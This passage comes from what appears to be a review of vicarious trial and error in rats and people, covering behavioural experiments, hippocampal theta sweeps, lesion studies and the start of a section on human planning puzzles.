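Miles and colleagues then trained standard machine classifiers on several features of each path, such as its duration and how well a smooth curve fitted it. The better of their two classifiers correctly classified 86% of test passes. It found 79% of the VTE passes, and 92% of the passes it flagged were VTE. The tests used equal numbers of VTE and ordinary passes, but only 142 of all 828 passes were VTE. With the same error rates on the full set, the classifier would find about 112 of the VTE passes and wrongly flag about 47 of the 686 others, so roughly 30% of the passes it flagged would be false alarms. Errors on this scale could easily hide or distort a small difference between conditions, though they would matter little for a large one.

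The raters' rule also separates VTE from latency. A rat that stops, looks only to the left and then goes left has not shown VTE, however long it took. Miles similarly says that deliberation and VTE may each occur without the other.

### What the pause might be for

Perhaps the rat scans to gather information from the doors, walls or smells around it. If so, VTE should be most common when the surroundings are new or have just changed, and rare when they have no bearing on the choice. Muenzinger and Gentry began with a similar assumption. Mizumori recounts in *Flexible decision-making is related to strategy learning, vicarious trial and error* that both saw a problem with it, because rats kept scanning when the two sides looked the same and so gave no clue to where the reward was.

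Other researchers have explained VTE as conflict. In the 1950s and 1960s, Gordon Bower and Kenneth Spence treated the head turns as learned responses to cues. On this account, each arm's cue attracts the rat when the rat sees it, and the rat turns between the cues until one attraction outweighs the other. A more recent version replaces attraction with value, so the head follows something like the running total in the drift-diffusion model. VTE should then peak when the two options are worth about the same.

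If Tolman was right that the rat is searching, VTE should appear once the rat knows enough to make predictions but has no settled response. It should fade as a habit forms and return when the habit no longer leads to the right choice.

Johnson, Varberg and colleagues combine information gathering with search. They describe VTE as a kind of directed foraging for information, in which the animal samples its memory instead of the physical space. Active inference, a mathematical theory of perception and action, gives this idea a formula:

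value of a course of action = expected reward + expected reduction in uncertainty.

Suppose a rat thinks that food is equally likely to be in either of two arms. Its uncertainty is 1 bit, and a pause that settled the question would remove all of it. Once the rat is 95% sure of one arm, only about 0.29 bits remain, so the same pause would remove less than a third as much. If pausing also takes time, the rat should stop doing it at some point in training. Simulated rats that follow this principle deliberate early in T-maze training and later stop. This explains why VTE declines, but not where the information comes from. The rat could reduce its uncertainty with its eyes, its nose or its memory, and only the use of memory to predict and compare outcomes would be search.

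### New surroundings or a change of course

Papale and colleagues designed a task in which these explanations predict VTE at different times. Rats ran laps of a T-maze in which one arm gave one food pellet after 1 second and the other gave three pellets after a delay that started anywhere from 1 to 30 seconds. Each visit to the three-pellet arm lengthened that delay by 1 second, and each visit to the one-pellet arm shortened it by 1 second. A rat could therefore bring a 20-second delay down to 7 seconds by visiting the one-pellet arm 13 more times than the three-pellet arm, and then hold it at about 7 seconds by alternating.

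The rats did roughly this. The researchers tracked the heads of 11 rats over 273 sessions of up to 100 laps and divided each session into three phases. In the investigation phase, which took up most of the first five laps, the rats alternated sides and learned which side had the delay and how long it was. In the titration phase, which was most common between laps 5 and 25, they often repeated one side to move the delay toward a preferred value, 7.4 seconds on average. In the exploitation phase, which accounted for 90% of laps by about lap 70, they mostly alternated sides and kept the delay steady.

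VTE stayed above the session average during titration and fell below it only during exploitation. If VTE served to explore the maze, it should have dropped sharply after investigation. The best predictor of VTE was whether the rat returned to the side it had just visited, which Papale and colleagues call an adjustment lap, or switched to the other side. They compared this difference with three other possible influences in separate analyses, so the percentages below are best compared within each row.

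| Other influence | Variation in VTE it explained | Variation explained by repeating or switching sides |
|---|---|---|
| Lap number | 9.5% | 24% |
| Length of the delay | 6.9% | 25% |
| Phase of the session | 0.2% | 5.9% |

VTE was highest on single adjustment laps surrounded by alternation laps. A need to gather information from the surroundings does not explain this well. By then the rat had often run the maze dozens of times that day, and nothing at the junction showed the current delay, because the tones that counted it down began only after the rat reached the feeder.

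Papale and colleagues conclude that VTE reflects search. But they define an adjustment lap by what the rat did, and rats naturally prefer to alternate, so a rat that repeats a side is also overriding its usual response. Papale and colleagues themselves note that VTE occurred when the immediate preference for switching sides worked against the longer-term goal. The simulated robot turned from side to side in similar circumstances, when two learned routes steered it in opposite directions. The experiment is good evidence against exploration as the explanation, but conflict between a habit and a goal could produce the same pattern whether or not the rat imagined anything.

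Hasz and Redish ran seven rats for a total of 26,481 laps on a maze with two forks per lap. Turning left at the first fork led to one version of the second fork 80% of the time and to another version 20% of the time, and turning right reversed those odds. Both versions were in the same place, and sounds and pictures on screens indicated which one the rat had reached. Each version had two feeders, and the delays at the four feeders drifted up and down during the session.

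This design can distinguish a stored policy from a system that works out consequences. Suppose a rat turns left, arrives by chance at the version that usually follows a right turn, and gets food quickly. A stored policy makes another left turn more likely, because the last one was rewarded quickly. A rat that uses its knowledge of the maze should turn right next time, since right is the more reliable way back to that feeder. A mixture of the two processes fitted the rats' choices better than either one alone.

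VTE at the first fork declined as a rat repeated the same pair of turns (median correlation −0.21, negative in all seven rats). The original abstract said that VTE at this fork increased, an error that Hasz and Redish (2018) corrected in *Corrigendum*. VTE at the second fork did not reliably change with repetition. It rose after an unexpected transition, but by only about 0.08 standard deviations after adjustment for differences between rats and sessions.

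Hasz and Redish interpret VTE at the first fork as deliberation that gives way to routine, and much of the VTE at the second fork as the interruption of a routine. But an unexpected sound and picture are also good reasons to look around, so gathering outside information explains the small rise in VTE at the second fork at least as well. They also suggest that rats enter a deliberative mode for a whole lap, because VTE at one fork was correlated with VTE at the other, but the correlation was very weak. In the analysis that found the stronger link, the score at one fork accounted for about half a percent of the variation at the other.

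The two-step task also tests whether VTE comes from conflict between the stored policy and the worked-out answer, which lead to different turns on the lap after an unexpected transition. If it does, VTE should have increased at the first fork of that lap. Hasz and Redish detected no overall increase, but the transition's effect depended on the previous delay and on whether the rat repeated its choice. This weakens the idea that VTE is simply a disagreement between two systems, but the combined effects are too complicated to rule it out.

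In both experiments, VTE seems to accompany changes in the rat's behavior more than changes in its surroundings. Mizumori's experiment separated the two. Thirteen rats ran 40 sessions on a plus-shaped maze, where the rule was either to return to the same arm or to alternate between two arms. The rule switched without any visible sign once 12 of the last 15 choices had followed it. Software estimated which strategy a rat was using on each trial from its choices alone. The learning point was the trial from which the rewarded strategy remained the most likely until the next switch.

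Rats showed VTE on about 15% of trials. The rate stayed close to average around rule switches, and VTE was no more common in the first 10 trials after a switch than in the last 10 before the next. It rose around the learning point, from three trials before to one trial after, and was below average 9 to 15 trials later. A rat should be most uncertain soon after its old strategy starts to fail, so the flat rate around rule switches is hard to explain if VTE simply tracks uncertainty. Search better explains the increase in scanning just before the rat settles on a new strategy.

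But the timing may depend on the task. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, repeatedly moved a reward to a new place and let rats find it again. Rats with an undamaged hippocampus showed more VTE before they found the reward than on later trials, when they knew where it was. A rat that hasn't yet found the reward may be considering where to look, but it also has more to gain from looking.

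### Closely matched options

If head movements reflect a simple competition between the values of the two options, VTE should be most common when those values are equal. In the adjustable-delay task, the values were about equal once a rat had brought the delay to its preferred length, yet VTE was low at that point. This is weaker evidence against simple competition than it seems, because by then the rats had also fallen into steady alternation, which they could keep up by habit without comparing the arms.

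A foraging task called Restaurant Row makes such a routine harder to use. Rats or mice run around a square track past four sites, each with a different flavour of food, where they can wait out a delay or move on. The delay varies from visit to visit, and each animal has a limit for each flavour beyond which it usually moves on. Huynh, Alstatt and colleagues (2021), in *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*, report in their summary of the results that animals take longer to decide and show more VTE when the delay is close to their limit. Animals therefore do hesitate more over options of equal value when each offer is new. Similarly, people choosing between two snacks look back and forth more when they like both about equally. Papale and colleagues had proposed much the same explanation for why these people differed from their rats, which was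 that the people could not predict the next choice and so had no chance to form a habit.

Huynh and colleagues adapted the foraging task for people and tested more than 300 participants, who steered through a virtual square track on a computer. At each corner the program offered a short video clip, of kittens or bicycle accidents for example, and stated how long they would have to wait for it. In another version, machines beside the computer dispensed real sweets and snacks. When an offer was close to their limit, people took longer to decide and were more likely to pause or reverse the direction they were turning. They also hesitated more when they went against their usual preferences or accepted an offer after rejecting the previous one.

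Smells from the options cannot explain this in the video version. People also did not need to look around to learn about an offer, since the program gave the type of clip and the length of the wait when they arrived. But on most versions of the track, turning left led to the screen and turning right led away from it, so a person who began to turn left and then went right may simply have changed their mind while moving. Evidence accumulation could produce the same reversal. More hesitation near the limit is good evidence that people and rodents weigh an offer in some way, but both accumulation and search predict it.

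### Whether hesitating goes with better choices

If VTE reflects search, it should improve decisions, and some evidence suggests that it does. Huynh and colleagues reported that mice that show more VTE on Restaurant Row are more likely to turn down poor offers. In Mizumori's experiment, errors outnumbered correct choices on VTE trials in only four of the 40 sessions.

That comparison needs a baseline. Rats in the experiment chose correctly on about 70% of all trials, so most VTE trials would end correctly even if VTE had nothing to do with accuracy. Mizumori also found that choices were correct 23.5 percentage points more often when VTE came near a learning point or during a change of strategy than when it came during inflexible periods. Mizumori takes VTE in these flexible periods as a sign of deliberation, and VTE in inflexible periods as a sign of uncertainty or indecision. The distinction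 is plausible, but accuracy in general also rises around the learning point, so some of the gap may reflect when the rats paused rather than what happened during the pause.

Older observations show that VTE and performance can be only loosely related. Gentry described some rats that showed VTE consistently but never learned the task well, and others that performed very well without the usual decline in VTE. Mizumori also cites a 2013 experiment by Schmidt and colleagues in which VTE usually preceded an error and was most common on difficult trials. Difficulty probably explains part of this disagreement. Hard trials produce both more hesitation and more mistakes, so VTE can accompany errors even if each pause makes an error less likely.

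The same problem affects the clearest study of head-scanning and performance in people. Santos-Pata and Verschure (2018), in *Human Vicarious Trial and Error Is Predictive of Spatial Navigation Performance*, had 20 people find targets in a symmetrical virtual maze as quickly as they could. One combination of start and target came up on 60% of trials and another on 28%. Participants moved with the keyboard and turned their virtual head with a mouse. The researchers made the head turn faster than the body to encourage participants to look around with it.

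Head-turning at the first junction dropped steeply over the first three trials of each combination and stayed higher for the rarer one. After performance levelled off, at around the sixth trial, the rarer route averaged 23 seconds and the common one 15. The more people turned their heads at the first junction, the longer and slower their routes tended to be. The simplest explanation is that people who did not know the way both looked around more and took longer routes. They also had good reason to look, because coloured patches on the walls were the only clues to where they were.

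Some studies of eye movements found a link in the other direction. Huynh and colleagues cite work by Joel Voss and Neal Cohen in which people who looked back at things they had already seen did better on difficult visual comparisons. They were looking at the items they had to compare, so a second look could supply information they had missed. A correlation in either direction doesn't show whether the looking itself affected the choice or something that caused the looking did. Even an experiment that prevented the turning would need careful interpretation, since the simulated robot did worse without turning even though it made no predictions.

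### Did VTE begin with mammals?

Bennett (2021), in *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution*, proposes that VTE first appeared in early mammals. Bennett argues that rodents, monkeys and people all show it, and that it depends partly on the neocortex, which Bennett treats as a mammalian structure. For other animals, the proposal rests on an absence of evidence, as Bennett reports in a companion paper, *Five Breakthroughs*, knowing of no study that has shown VTE in a non-mammal.

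Few researchers may have looked for VTE in lizards, fish and birds. The standard scoring methods were developed on rats with lights on their heads in narrow corridors, and a fair comparison would give these other animals similar choices and score them in the same way. Researchers have also used a fairly broad definition of VTE in primates. Some of the evidence from monkeys and people consists of eye movements back and forth between two objects. Papale and colleagues note that in Allan Schrier and Marie Povar's 1979 study of monkeys, these movements became less frequent as the monkeys mastered a task, as VTE does in rats, but were unrelated to how fast the monkeys learned. If such eye movements count as VTE, a bird's glances from one perch to another before flying might count too.

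The mammals in the comparison are also too closely related to support the conclusion. Rodents and primates belong to the same branch of the placental mammals, so a behaviour they share could date from their common ancestor, which lived long after the first mammals. Opossums and platypuses would provide a better test. The claim about VTE is also separate from any claim about planning. In a review, Mugan, Procyk and colleagues treat both mammals and birds as animals whose decisions require planning and sampling information. Fruit flies also take longer over hard choices, so slowness alone is not confined to mammals.

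### What a turn of the head brings in

When a rat turns toward an arm, it points its eyes, ears, nose and whiskers that way. Santos-Pata and Verschure cite research that links head-scanning in rats to novelty and suggests that they scan to take in sensory information. Papale and colleagues made that information largely useless for the choice by making the delay depend on the rat's own earlier visits. If rats still scan in such a task, they are probably not doing so to see how long they will have to wait.

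The sight or smell of an arm may still matter, because it can remind a rat of what happened there. The head turn would then both bring in outside information and start a search of memory. Testing rats in the dark, or with identical screens around the junction, could show whether they need the reminder, but not what they retrieve. One rat might recall only a stored value for each arm as it faces that arm, then choose the arm with the higher value. Another might imagine running down each arm to the food. Both could turn their heads in the same way, on the same laps and for the same length of time.

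## The hippocampus during hesitation: recordings and lesions

Recordings from the hippocampus could help tell these two rats apart, because cells there can signal places where the animal is not. If a rat imagines the run to the food, cells that normally fire in that arm should fire while it is still at the junction. A rat that only recalls a stored value does not need this activity.

### How researchers decode a position

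Each place cell in the hippocampus has a place field, the one part of the surroundings where it mostly fires. Grid cells, which lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, a major source of input to the hippocampus, fire at many regularly spaced spots. While a rat runs, both kinds of cell fire in time with the theta rhythm, a wave of activity that repeats about eight times a second. Place cells for the rat's current position fire early in each cycle, and those for places further ahead fire later. This sequence, which traces a path outward from the rat, is called a theta sweep.

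Sweeps are too fast to show up in a cell's average firing, so researchers decode them from many cells at once. They first measure how fast each cell fires, on average, at every position in the maze. Then they take the spikes from a few hundredths of a second and calculate which position best accounts for them. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, used the standard formula. If cell *i* fires at an average rate *f*ᵢ(*x*) at position *x*, and it produced *s*ᵢ spikes in a window of length Δ*t*, then

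probability of *x* ∝ ∏ *f*ᵢ(*x*)^*s*ᵢ × exp(−Δ*t* · Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*)),

where the product and the sum run over all the cells. The decoded position is the one with the highest probability.

Suppose one cell fires 10 times a second in the left arm and once a second in the right, and another cell does the reverse. The exponential term is the same for both arms. One spike from the first cell makes the left arm ten times as likely as the right (91% against 9%), and two spikes make it a hundred times as likely.

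The calculation compares only positions on the researcher's map, so if the cells signal a position missing from the map, the result is still the mapped position that fits best. This matters a lot for mazes because the map usually covers only the track.

### One arm, then the other

In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish reported activity that closely fits Tolman's idea of VTE. They recorded from CA3, a subregion of the hippocampus, while rats ran mazes made of T-shaped choices. When a rat paused at a choice point, the position decoded from this activity moved away from the rat's actual location, down one arm and then the other. It moved ahead of the rat more than behind it, which suggests that the activity represented possible routes rather than a memory of the route just taken. Johnson and Redish saw similar activity at other important decisions, such as when a rat was recovering from an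 error.

The rat hippocampus can represent alternative paths even when the animal does not pause. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, recorded from rats that ran toward a fork at up to about 50 centimetres a second and had to remember which arm to take. Cells for the left arm and cells for the right arm could fire on alternate theta cycles, so that each arm was represented for about 125 milliseconds at a time. Kay and colleagues found 141 periods in which the decoded arm changed on at least four cycles in a row, of which 93 were individually unlikely to be chance. These periods were common at high speed, without any head-scanning.

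At this rate, a rat could represent two options in a quarter of a second without slowing down. If the sweeps are part of a search, a rat that doesn't hesitate may still be searching. A rat that stops for a second has time for four sweeps down each arm, so the pause is much longer than it would need to represent both routes once.

The decoded arm did not reliably predict which way the rat would turn. This counts against the idea that the sweeps steer the rat more than it counts against search, because a system that compares two routes has to represent the one it rejects, and the result of the comparison may appear elsewhere in the brain. Kay and colleagues also found that cells' tendency to fire on alternate cycles was strongest as rats approached the fork, where a comparison would be useful.

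### Alternation with nothing to choose

Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, found the same alternation in rats with no fork in front of them. They recorded from 16 rats searching for scattered food in an open box 1.5 metres square. The sweeps in and around the entorhinal cortex went out about 24 degrees to one side of the head, then the other, and covered 22 centimetres on average. Three sweeps in a row alternated sides in 80% of cases, compared with 61% when the researchers shuffled the directions. Place cells in the hippocampus followed the same pattern, about 19 milliseconds later in the six rats with recordings from both areas.

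The alternation continued in darkness and in places new to the rat. On narrow raised tracks, the sweeps pointed off the sides, over empty space where the rat had never been and could not go. The alternation even continued in REM sleep, when the direction signal that accompanies the sweeps alternated in 70% of groups of three, against 50% expected by chance. In slow-wave sleep, which lacks a regular theta rhythm, the signal hardly alternated.

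Vollan and colleagues think the alternation is an efficient way to cover the surroundings. They simulated an agent that aims each sweep to overlap as little as possible with the area its earlier sweeps covered. This rule involves no goals or choices. When the agent moved in a straight line, its sweeps settled into alternating about 33 degrees to either side. *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation* also produces the alternation in simulation, using cells that respond less for a while after they fire.

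Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026), in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, tested whether an entorhinal signal that constantly sweeps left and right, even away from a fork, is enough to produce the alternation that Kay and colleagues saw. In their simulation, a rat runs up the one-metre stem of a T-maze toward two half-metre arms. During the first half of every 100-millisecond theta cycle, the entorhinal signal stays at the rat's position. During the second half, it moves away at 8 metres a second, 20 degrees to the left in one cycle and 20 degrees to the right in the next, regardless of the maze's edges. Each simulated place cell fires according to how close the signal comes to the centre of its field.

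With these figures, a sweep is 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 metres long, which takes it 38 centimetres forward and 14 to the side. If the rat is 38 centimetres short of the junction, a leftward sweep crosses the empty corner between the stem and the left arm and ends inside the arm, 14 centimetres from the centre of the stem. The decoder has no positions in the empty corner, so it matches the signal to a point on the stem or in the arm, whichever is nearer. The decoded path therefore runs up the stem and turns left. A tenth of a second later, another runs up the stem and turns right. The simulation has no goal and its sweeps never follow a route, yet the decoded paths look like a rat considering its two routes.

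The result held when Nakano and colleagues gave some place cells fields outside the maze and when they drove the place cells with three sets of simulated grid cells. The simulation also suggests why Kay and colleagues saw the strongest alternation near the fork. Leftward and rightward sweeps excite much the same cells when the animal is far down the stem, but near the fork they excite cells for different arms, so the alternation becomes visible.

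Nakano and colleagues then analysed real recordings that Vollan's group had made from one rat in an M-shaped maze, a T-maze whose arms each turn another corner before the reward. The data cover 287 cells in the hippocampus and 681 in the entorhinal cortex and the neighbouring parasubiculum. As the rat approached the fork, its hippocampal sweeps alternated between the arms. They also alternated on return runs, when the rule always required a turn into the centre arm. At the outer corners, where the track led only one way, cells for the arm ahead and cells for the corner fired on alternate cycles.

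In each case, entorhinal cells that preferred the matching direction fired first. On the approach to the fork, their lead averaged about 35 milliseconds in the cells that alternated most strongly, and 17 to 23 milliseconds when the researchers included cells that alternated less strongly. The shorter figures are close to the lead that Vollan and colleagues measured in six rats. A lead fits the idea that the hippocampus receives its sweeps from the entorhinal cortex, although a third region could also drive both areas with different delays. *A bihemispheric circuit mechanism underlies alternating theta sweeps in parahippocampal networks*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports that silencing the entorhinal and parasubicular cells in one half of the brain biased the sweeps toward the opposite side.

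Some of the single-rat evidence is weaker than it appears. The rat briefly entered the dead end at the outer corner on 4 of 20 runs, so even there it had something like an alternative. Nakano and colleagues tried to show that the sweeps go straight over the edges of the maze instead of following the track. Straight sweeps should overshoot when the rat gets close to the fork, so cells for the arms should fire most a little earlier. In the 21 cells they tested, firing did peak before the fork. But they picked the point of highest firing and then tested whether firing there was higher than at the fork, which favours a positive result. The difference only just reached significance.

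Alternation may begin as automatic scanning and still be useful at a fork. If other brain areas use the sweeps to assess the places they reach, the rat is searching, whatever starts the sweeps. This is a better defence of search than the claim that rats compare routes all the time, even on return runs when they don't need to. That claim is harder to believe of sweeps over empty space or during sleep.

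To separate these possibilities, Nakano and colleagues propose an F-shaped maze, with both choice arms to the right of the stem. Sweeps that alternated between the two arms could not come from a fixed left-right rhythm. If the sweeps kept going left and right instead, rats that did worse than in a T-maze would probably be relying on the sweeps to choose, while rats that did equally well would have to be choosing in some other way.

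### Sweeps that point at a target

The rats in the open-box recordings were looking for food whose location they could not know in advance. Sweeps are different when a rat is heading for a known location. Yu and colleagues analysed recordings from the Honeycomb maze, which consists of 61 hexagonal platforms that the experimenters can raise and lower. A rat waits on one platform for about 10 seconds until two neighbouring platforms rise, and then steps onto one of them. It repeats this until it reaches the platform where it has learned to expect food. The route is often indirect, and rats often turn on the spot while they wait, so the directions of the goal, the movement and the head all differ.

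The goal was unmarked, so the rats had to remember where it was. The 137,651 sweeps recorded from five rats clustered most tightly around the direction of the goal, less around the direction of movement and only weakly around the direction of the head. When a rat moved away from the goal, the sweeps extended behind the rat. After the experimenters changed the goal, four rats learned the new location, and their sweeps then pointed more toward it than toward the old one.

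Yu and colleagues also compared the last five seconds of each wait before good and bad choices. Sweeps clustered more tightly around the goal direction before the rat chose the platform nearer the goal. Rats made more mistakes when they were far from the goal, but the difference remained after each of two corrections for distance. With only five rats, the evidence is moderate (*p* = 0.03 and 0.01 in one-sided tests).

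In the Honeycomb maze, the target was a remembered place. *Adaptive modulation of theta sweeps in the brain's navigation circuit* (Vollan, Schellenberger and colleagues, 2026) showed that sweeps can also target something the rat has only just noticed. According to Norwegian SciTech News' *The Brain's Searchlight* (2026), the researchers let rats chase food tied to a fishing rod. The sweeps became narrower and faster, and pointed at the food. When a rat lost track of the food for a few hundred milliseconds and then found it again, the sweeps turned to the food's new position before the rat's head did.

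To test whether the sweeps simply reflected preparation to turn the body, the researchers looked at rare moments when the food swung around behind the rat, so that the rat had to turn its head one way while the food kept moving the other way. The sweeps followed the food, sometimes while the rat sat still. Ordinary head-direction cells kept signalling the way the head faced during the chase. In another test, rats walked into a dead-end tunnel too narrow to turn around in. Just before they backed out, the direction signal flipped to point toward the exit behind them. The cells whose signal departed from the head's direction were in the parasubiculum.

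In *Goal-directed hippocampal theta sweeps during memory-guided navigation*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) at Cornell describe both kinds of sweep in the hippocampus: stereotyped sweeps that alternate between left and right, and sweeps that point to goals and develop with learning. The rats either foraged at random for water or learned the locations of three water sources that moved from session to session (Mesa, 2026, *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate*). In the memory task, the alternating sweeps continued, with goal-directed sweeps in between that were coordinated with activity in the prefrontal cortex.

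Tang and colleagues report that these sweeps predicted the path the rat was about to take, but Yu and colleagues found no correlation between a sweep's direction and the rat's next movements. The difference may be due to the mazes. In an open space, a rat that remembers a goal can run straight to it, so a sweep toward the goal also follows the path the rat is about to take. In the Honeycomb maze, the platforms usually force the rat to take a detour.

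### Pointing at a goal and comparing routes

Redish told Mesa that researchers have argued for about 30 years over whether theta sweeps scan the surroundings or help with planning. The new recordings suggest the sweeps can do both. But "planning" here may mean only holding a goal in mind, whereas search requires the rat to compare alternatives.

In the Honeycomb maze, the rat cannot use sweeps before a choice to evaluate the two platforms, because it does not yet know which two will rise. The sweeps could give it a direction to use later. Suppose the goal lies due north, and platforms rise 30 and 90 degrees away from north. A rat that remembers the direction of the goal can take the one at 30 degrees. It has to compare the two platforms, but it does not need to work out where either would lead next. A rat that chooses this way could go the wrong way around an obstacle, a mistake that searching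 further ahead would avoid.

Yu and colleagues simulated these sweeps with a ring of direction cells that drives a sheet of place cells. Without further input, the simulated sweeps alternate around the direction of movement. When the researchers add a signal for the direction of the goal, the sweeps turn toward the goal, much as they do in the rats. This signal comes from outside the simulation, so the simulation does not choose the goal or compare routes. Yu and colleagues suggest that in the brain the signal comes from the retrosplenial cortex or the medial prefrontal cortex. If a rat does compare goals, it may already have finished by the time the sweeps point at one.

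The link between sweeps and correct choices also does not prove that the sweeps influence the choices. A rat that remembers the goal well on a particular trial should have both better-aimed sweeps and better choices, whether or not one affects the other.

In *Hippocampal representations of alternative possibilities are flexibly generated to meet cognitive demands*, Comrie, Monroe and colleagues (2024) present evidence that the hippocampus can represent several options at once. As their rats foraged among patches where the chance of a reward kept changing, the hippocampus represented multiple alternatives on paths ahead of and behind the animal, including some in distant patches. Nakano and colleagues accept that representations of such remote places are hard to explain if the hippocampus merely copies a straight entorhinal sweep. So a rat can probably generate alternatives in the way search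 requires.

Search also requires an estimate of how good each alternative is, which place cells don't obviously provide. In 2009, Matthijs van der Meer and Redish reported that cells in the rat's ventral striatum that respond to reward also fired at the choice point, before the rat had received any reward. This activity is closer to an evaluation than place cell activity is. To show that the rat compares the alternatives, though, researchers would need to find that the expected reward changed with the arm the sweep had just reached, and that the rat then tended to pick the arm with the higher value.

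Most of these recordings also provide little evidence about hesitation, because they come from moving animals. Kay and colleagues analysed walking and running, and Vollan's group detected sweeps in the open box only at speeds above 15 centimetres a second. Yu and colleagues set a minimum of 2 centimetres a second, which includes rats turning slowly on their platform but excludes rats standing still. Johnson and Redish did record pauses at a fork, and some of the observations from the chase and the tunnel are of rats that had stopped.

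The default sweeps suggest that the decoded position Johnson and Redish saw may have run down one arm and then the other simply because the rat turned its head toward each in turn. If sweeps normally stay within about 24 degrees of the head's direction, they would enter whichever arm the rat faced. It is uncertain whether the pattern seen in running rats holds when they pause. The recordings from the chase show that sweeps do not have to follow the head, so researchers could test this explanation by checking whether sweeps at a fork reach an arm before the rat turns to face it.

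### Rats that turn back

Rats can also hesitate after committing to an arm, and then change their minds. Shijie Gu (2025), in *This is your brain when you change your mind*, describes five rats that collected milk from a home arm and from four outer arms that were each a metre long. The milk arrived in a fixed order that the rats had to discover. Rats often stopped partway down an outer arm, backed out or turned around, and went to another, some on up to 20% of their attempts. The arm they ended up in was correct more often than the one they had first entered.

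If a rat turned back because it had imagined a better arm, hippocampal activity representing that arm should appear before the rat stopped. Gu found little sign of this. Until the rat stopped, the decoded position mostly matched its actual position. As the rat left the arm, the decoded position moved toward the end of that arm, and often to other arms as well. A later account of the study, *Naturalistic behavior and self-generated neural activity predictive of self-correction*, also describes activity that was mostly local at first and represented distant alternatives only after the rat had begun to reverse.

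The alternatives may still have helped the rat decide where to go next. In Gu's analysis, the arms that appeared in the decoded activity predicted the rat's next destination, and rats chose correctly about 1.4 times as often when other arms had appeared (for example, 70% of the time instead of 50%). But as in the Honeycomb maze, a rat with a clearer memory might show both more activity for other arms and better choices.

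In these recordings, the alternatives appeared after the rat had stopped, and something else seems to have made it stop. Part of the delay might then reflect search, but the start of the delay would not. An observer who saw only the rat stop, turn and choose a better arm would probably conclude that it stopped in order to think.

### Lesions, inactivation and ripples

Lesions can show whether rats need the hippocampus to hesitate. Bett and colleagues destroyed it in some rats and compared them with undamaged rats on two kinds of task. In the task with the moving reward, undamaged rats scanned more before they found the new location than afterwards. Rats without a hippocampus did not show this difference, and they made more mistakes. In a visual discrimination, where the rats only had to learn which cue marked the reward, the damage affected neither learning nor VTE. When the researchers added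 another option to the visual task, both groups scanned more and made more errors.

A rat without a hippocampus can still look back and forth, and do it more when it has more options, so head-scanning alone is not evidence of hippocampal sweeps. The hippocampus seems to matter for adjusting the scanning to what the rat knows about places. This fits the view that VTE in spatial tasks involves imagining routes, but it also fits a simpler account, in which a rat that cannot remember where it has already looked has no reason to scan differently before and after it finds the food.

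An earlier experiment on a visual task gave a different result. In 1995, Dan Hu and Abram Amsel trained rats to tell black from white over 25 days and counted each turn of the head from one side to the other. Rats with hippocampal damage made fewer turns than undamaged rats, and they learned much more slowly or never learned at all. The damaged rats that Bett and colleagues studied learned and scanned normally on the visual task. This difference in learning may explain the different results, because rats that fail to learn may never reach the stage at which scanning is common.

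Temporary inactivation avoids some of the problems of permanent damage, because a rat can learn a task first and perform it later with part of its hippocampus inactivated. Meyer-Mueller and colleagues reported in 2020 that inactivating the dorsal hippocampus altered deliberation in rats, while inactivating the ventral hippocampus did not. Goal-directed sweeps also occur in the dorsal hippocampus, where Yu and colleagues made their recordings.

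Brandy Schmidt, Anneke Duin and David Redish (2019) used a drug-activated receptor to disrupt the medial prefrontal cortex in rats on Restaurant Row, the foraging task with four flavours of food. The rats showed less VTE, and their hippocampal theta sequences became fewer and less orderly. This is better evidence than a correlation that hesitation and sweeps are linked, and it supports the idea that the prefrontal cortex helps start the sweeps. But the disruption could have reduced VTE and the sweeps independently.

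Directly disturbing the theta rhythm has given results that count against the sweeps' role in choice. Nakano and colleagues describe two experiments on the medial septum, a region that helps generate the rhythm. When Quirk and colleagues disturbed the rhythm during a maze task, performance suffered if they did so on the return run, but not if they did so in the centre arm, on the way to the choice. Zhang and colleagues also found that stimulating the septum in the centre arm did no harm. If rats chose by comparing sweeps as they approached the fork, disturbing the rhythm there should have hurt performance most.

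Nakano and colleagues take these results to mean that theta helps rats store memories more than retrieve them. On the return run, for instance, a rat has to register which arm it has just visited. The experiments are less decisive about search in general, because a rat that has to alternate between two arms only needs to remember the last one and go to the other, without comparing outcomes. A stronger test would be to disturb theta at the fork in a task like the one with adjustable delays, when rats break their routine.

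Rats may also do some of their searching before they reach the fork. When a rat rests or eats, its hippocampus produces sharp-wave ripples, short bursts of synchronised firing in which place cells often fire in sequences that trace whole routes. Yu and colleagues found 537 such sequences in rats that stood still in the Honeycomb maze. The sequences were longer than theta sweeps and tended to point toward the goal, although the rats had never been able to run straight there.

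Papale, Zielinski and colleagues (2016) found an inverse relation between ripples at the feeder and VTE at the choice point. Rats had fewer ripples just after showing VTE, and they showed less VTE at the next choices when the ripple rate at the feeder had risen. Disrupting the ripples increased VTE, so the relation probably doesn't arise only because both change with practice.

One would expect this if rats could plan at the feeder and then run through the fork without stopping. Papale, Zielinski and colleagues preferred to link ripples to certainty, suggesting that rats consolidate what they know once they have decided what to do. Impaired memory could also explain the intervention's effect, since a rat that has lost its ripples may remember less about the maze, and rats that are unsure of a maze look around more.

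## Thinking time and problem depth in people

An experimenter can explain a new puzzle to a person in a few minutes, which avoids the long training that may turn a rat's choices into habits. The experimenter can then vary how many steps ahead the person has to look and measure the time before the first move. This should show how thinking time grows with depth if the puzzles differ only in depth, but deep puzzles usually differ from shallow ones in other ways too.

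### Puzzles and mazes with a set number of steps

In the Tower of London, a test devised by the psychologist Tim Shallice, three coloured balls sit on three pegs that have room for one, two and three balls. The person has to turn one arrangement into another, moving one ball at a time. The usual measure of depth is the smallest number of moves needed, often between two and five.

Puzzles that need the same number of moves can differ a lot in difficulty, depending on the starting arrangement, the goal and the number of ways to get there. *Deconstructing the Tower of London* identifies the availability of alternative moves as a predictor of performance, along with conflict moves, which are necessary for the solution but do not put a disc in its final place. A five-move puzzle has room for more of both than a two-move puzzle, so people may think longer about it for reasons other than its depth.

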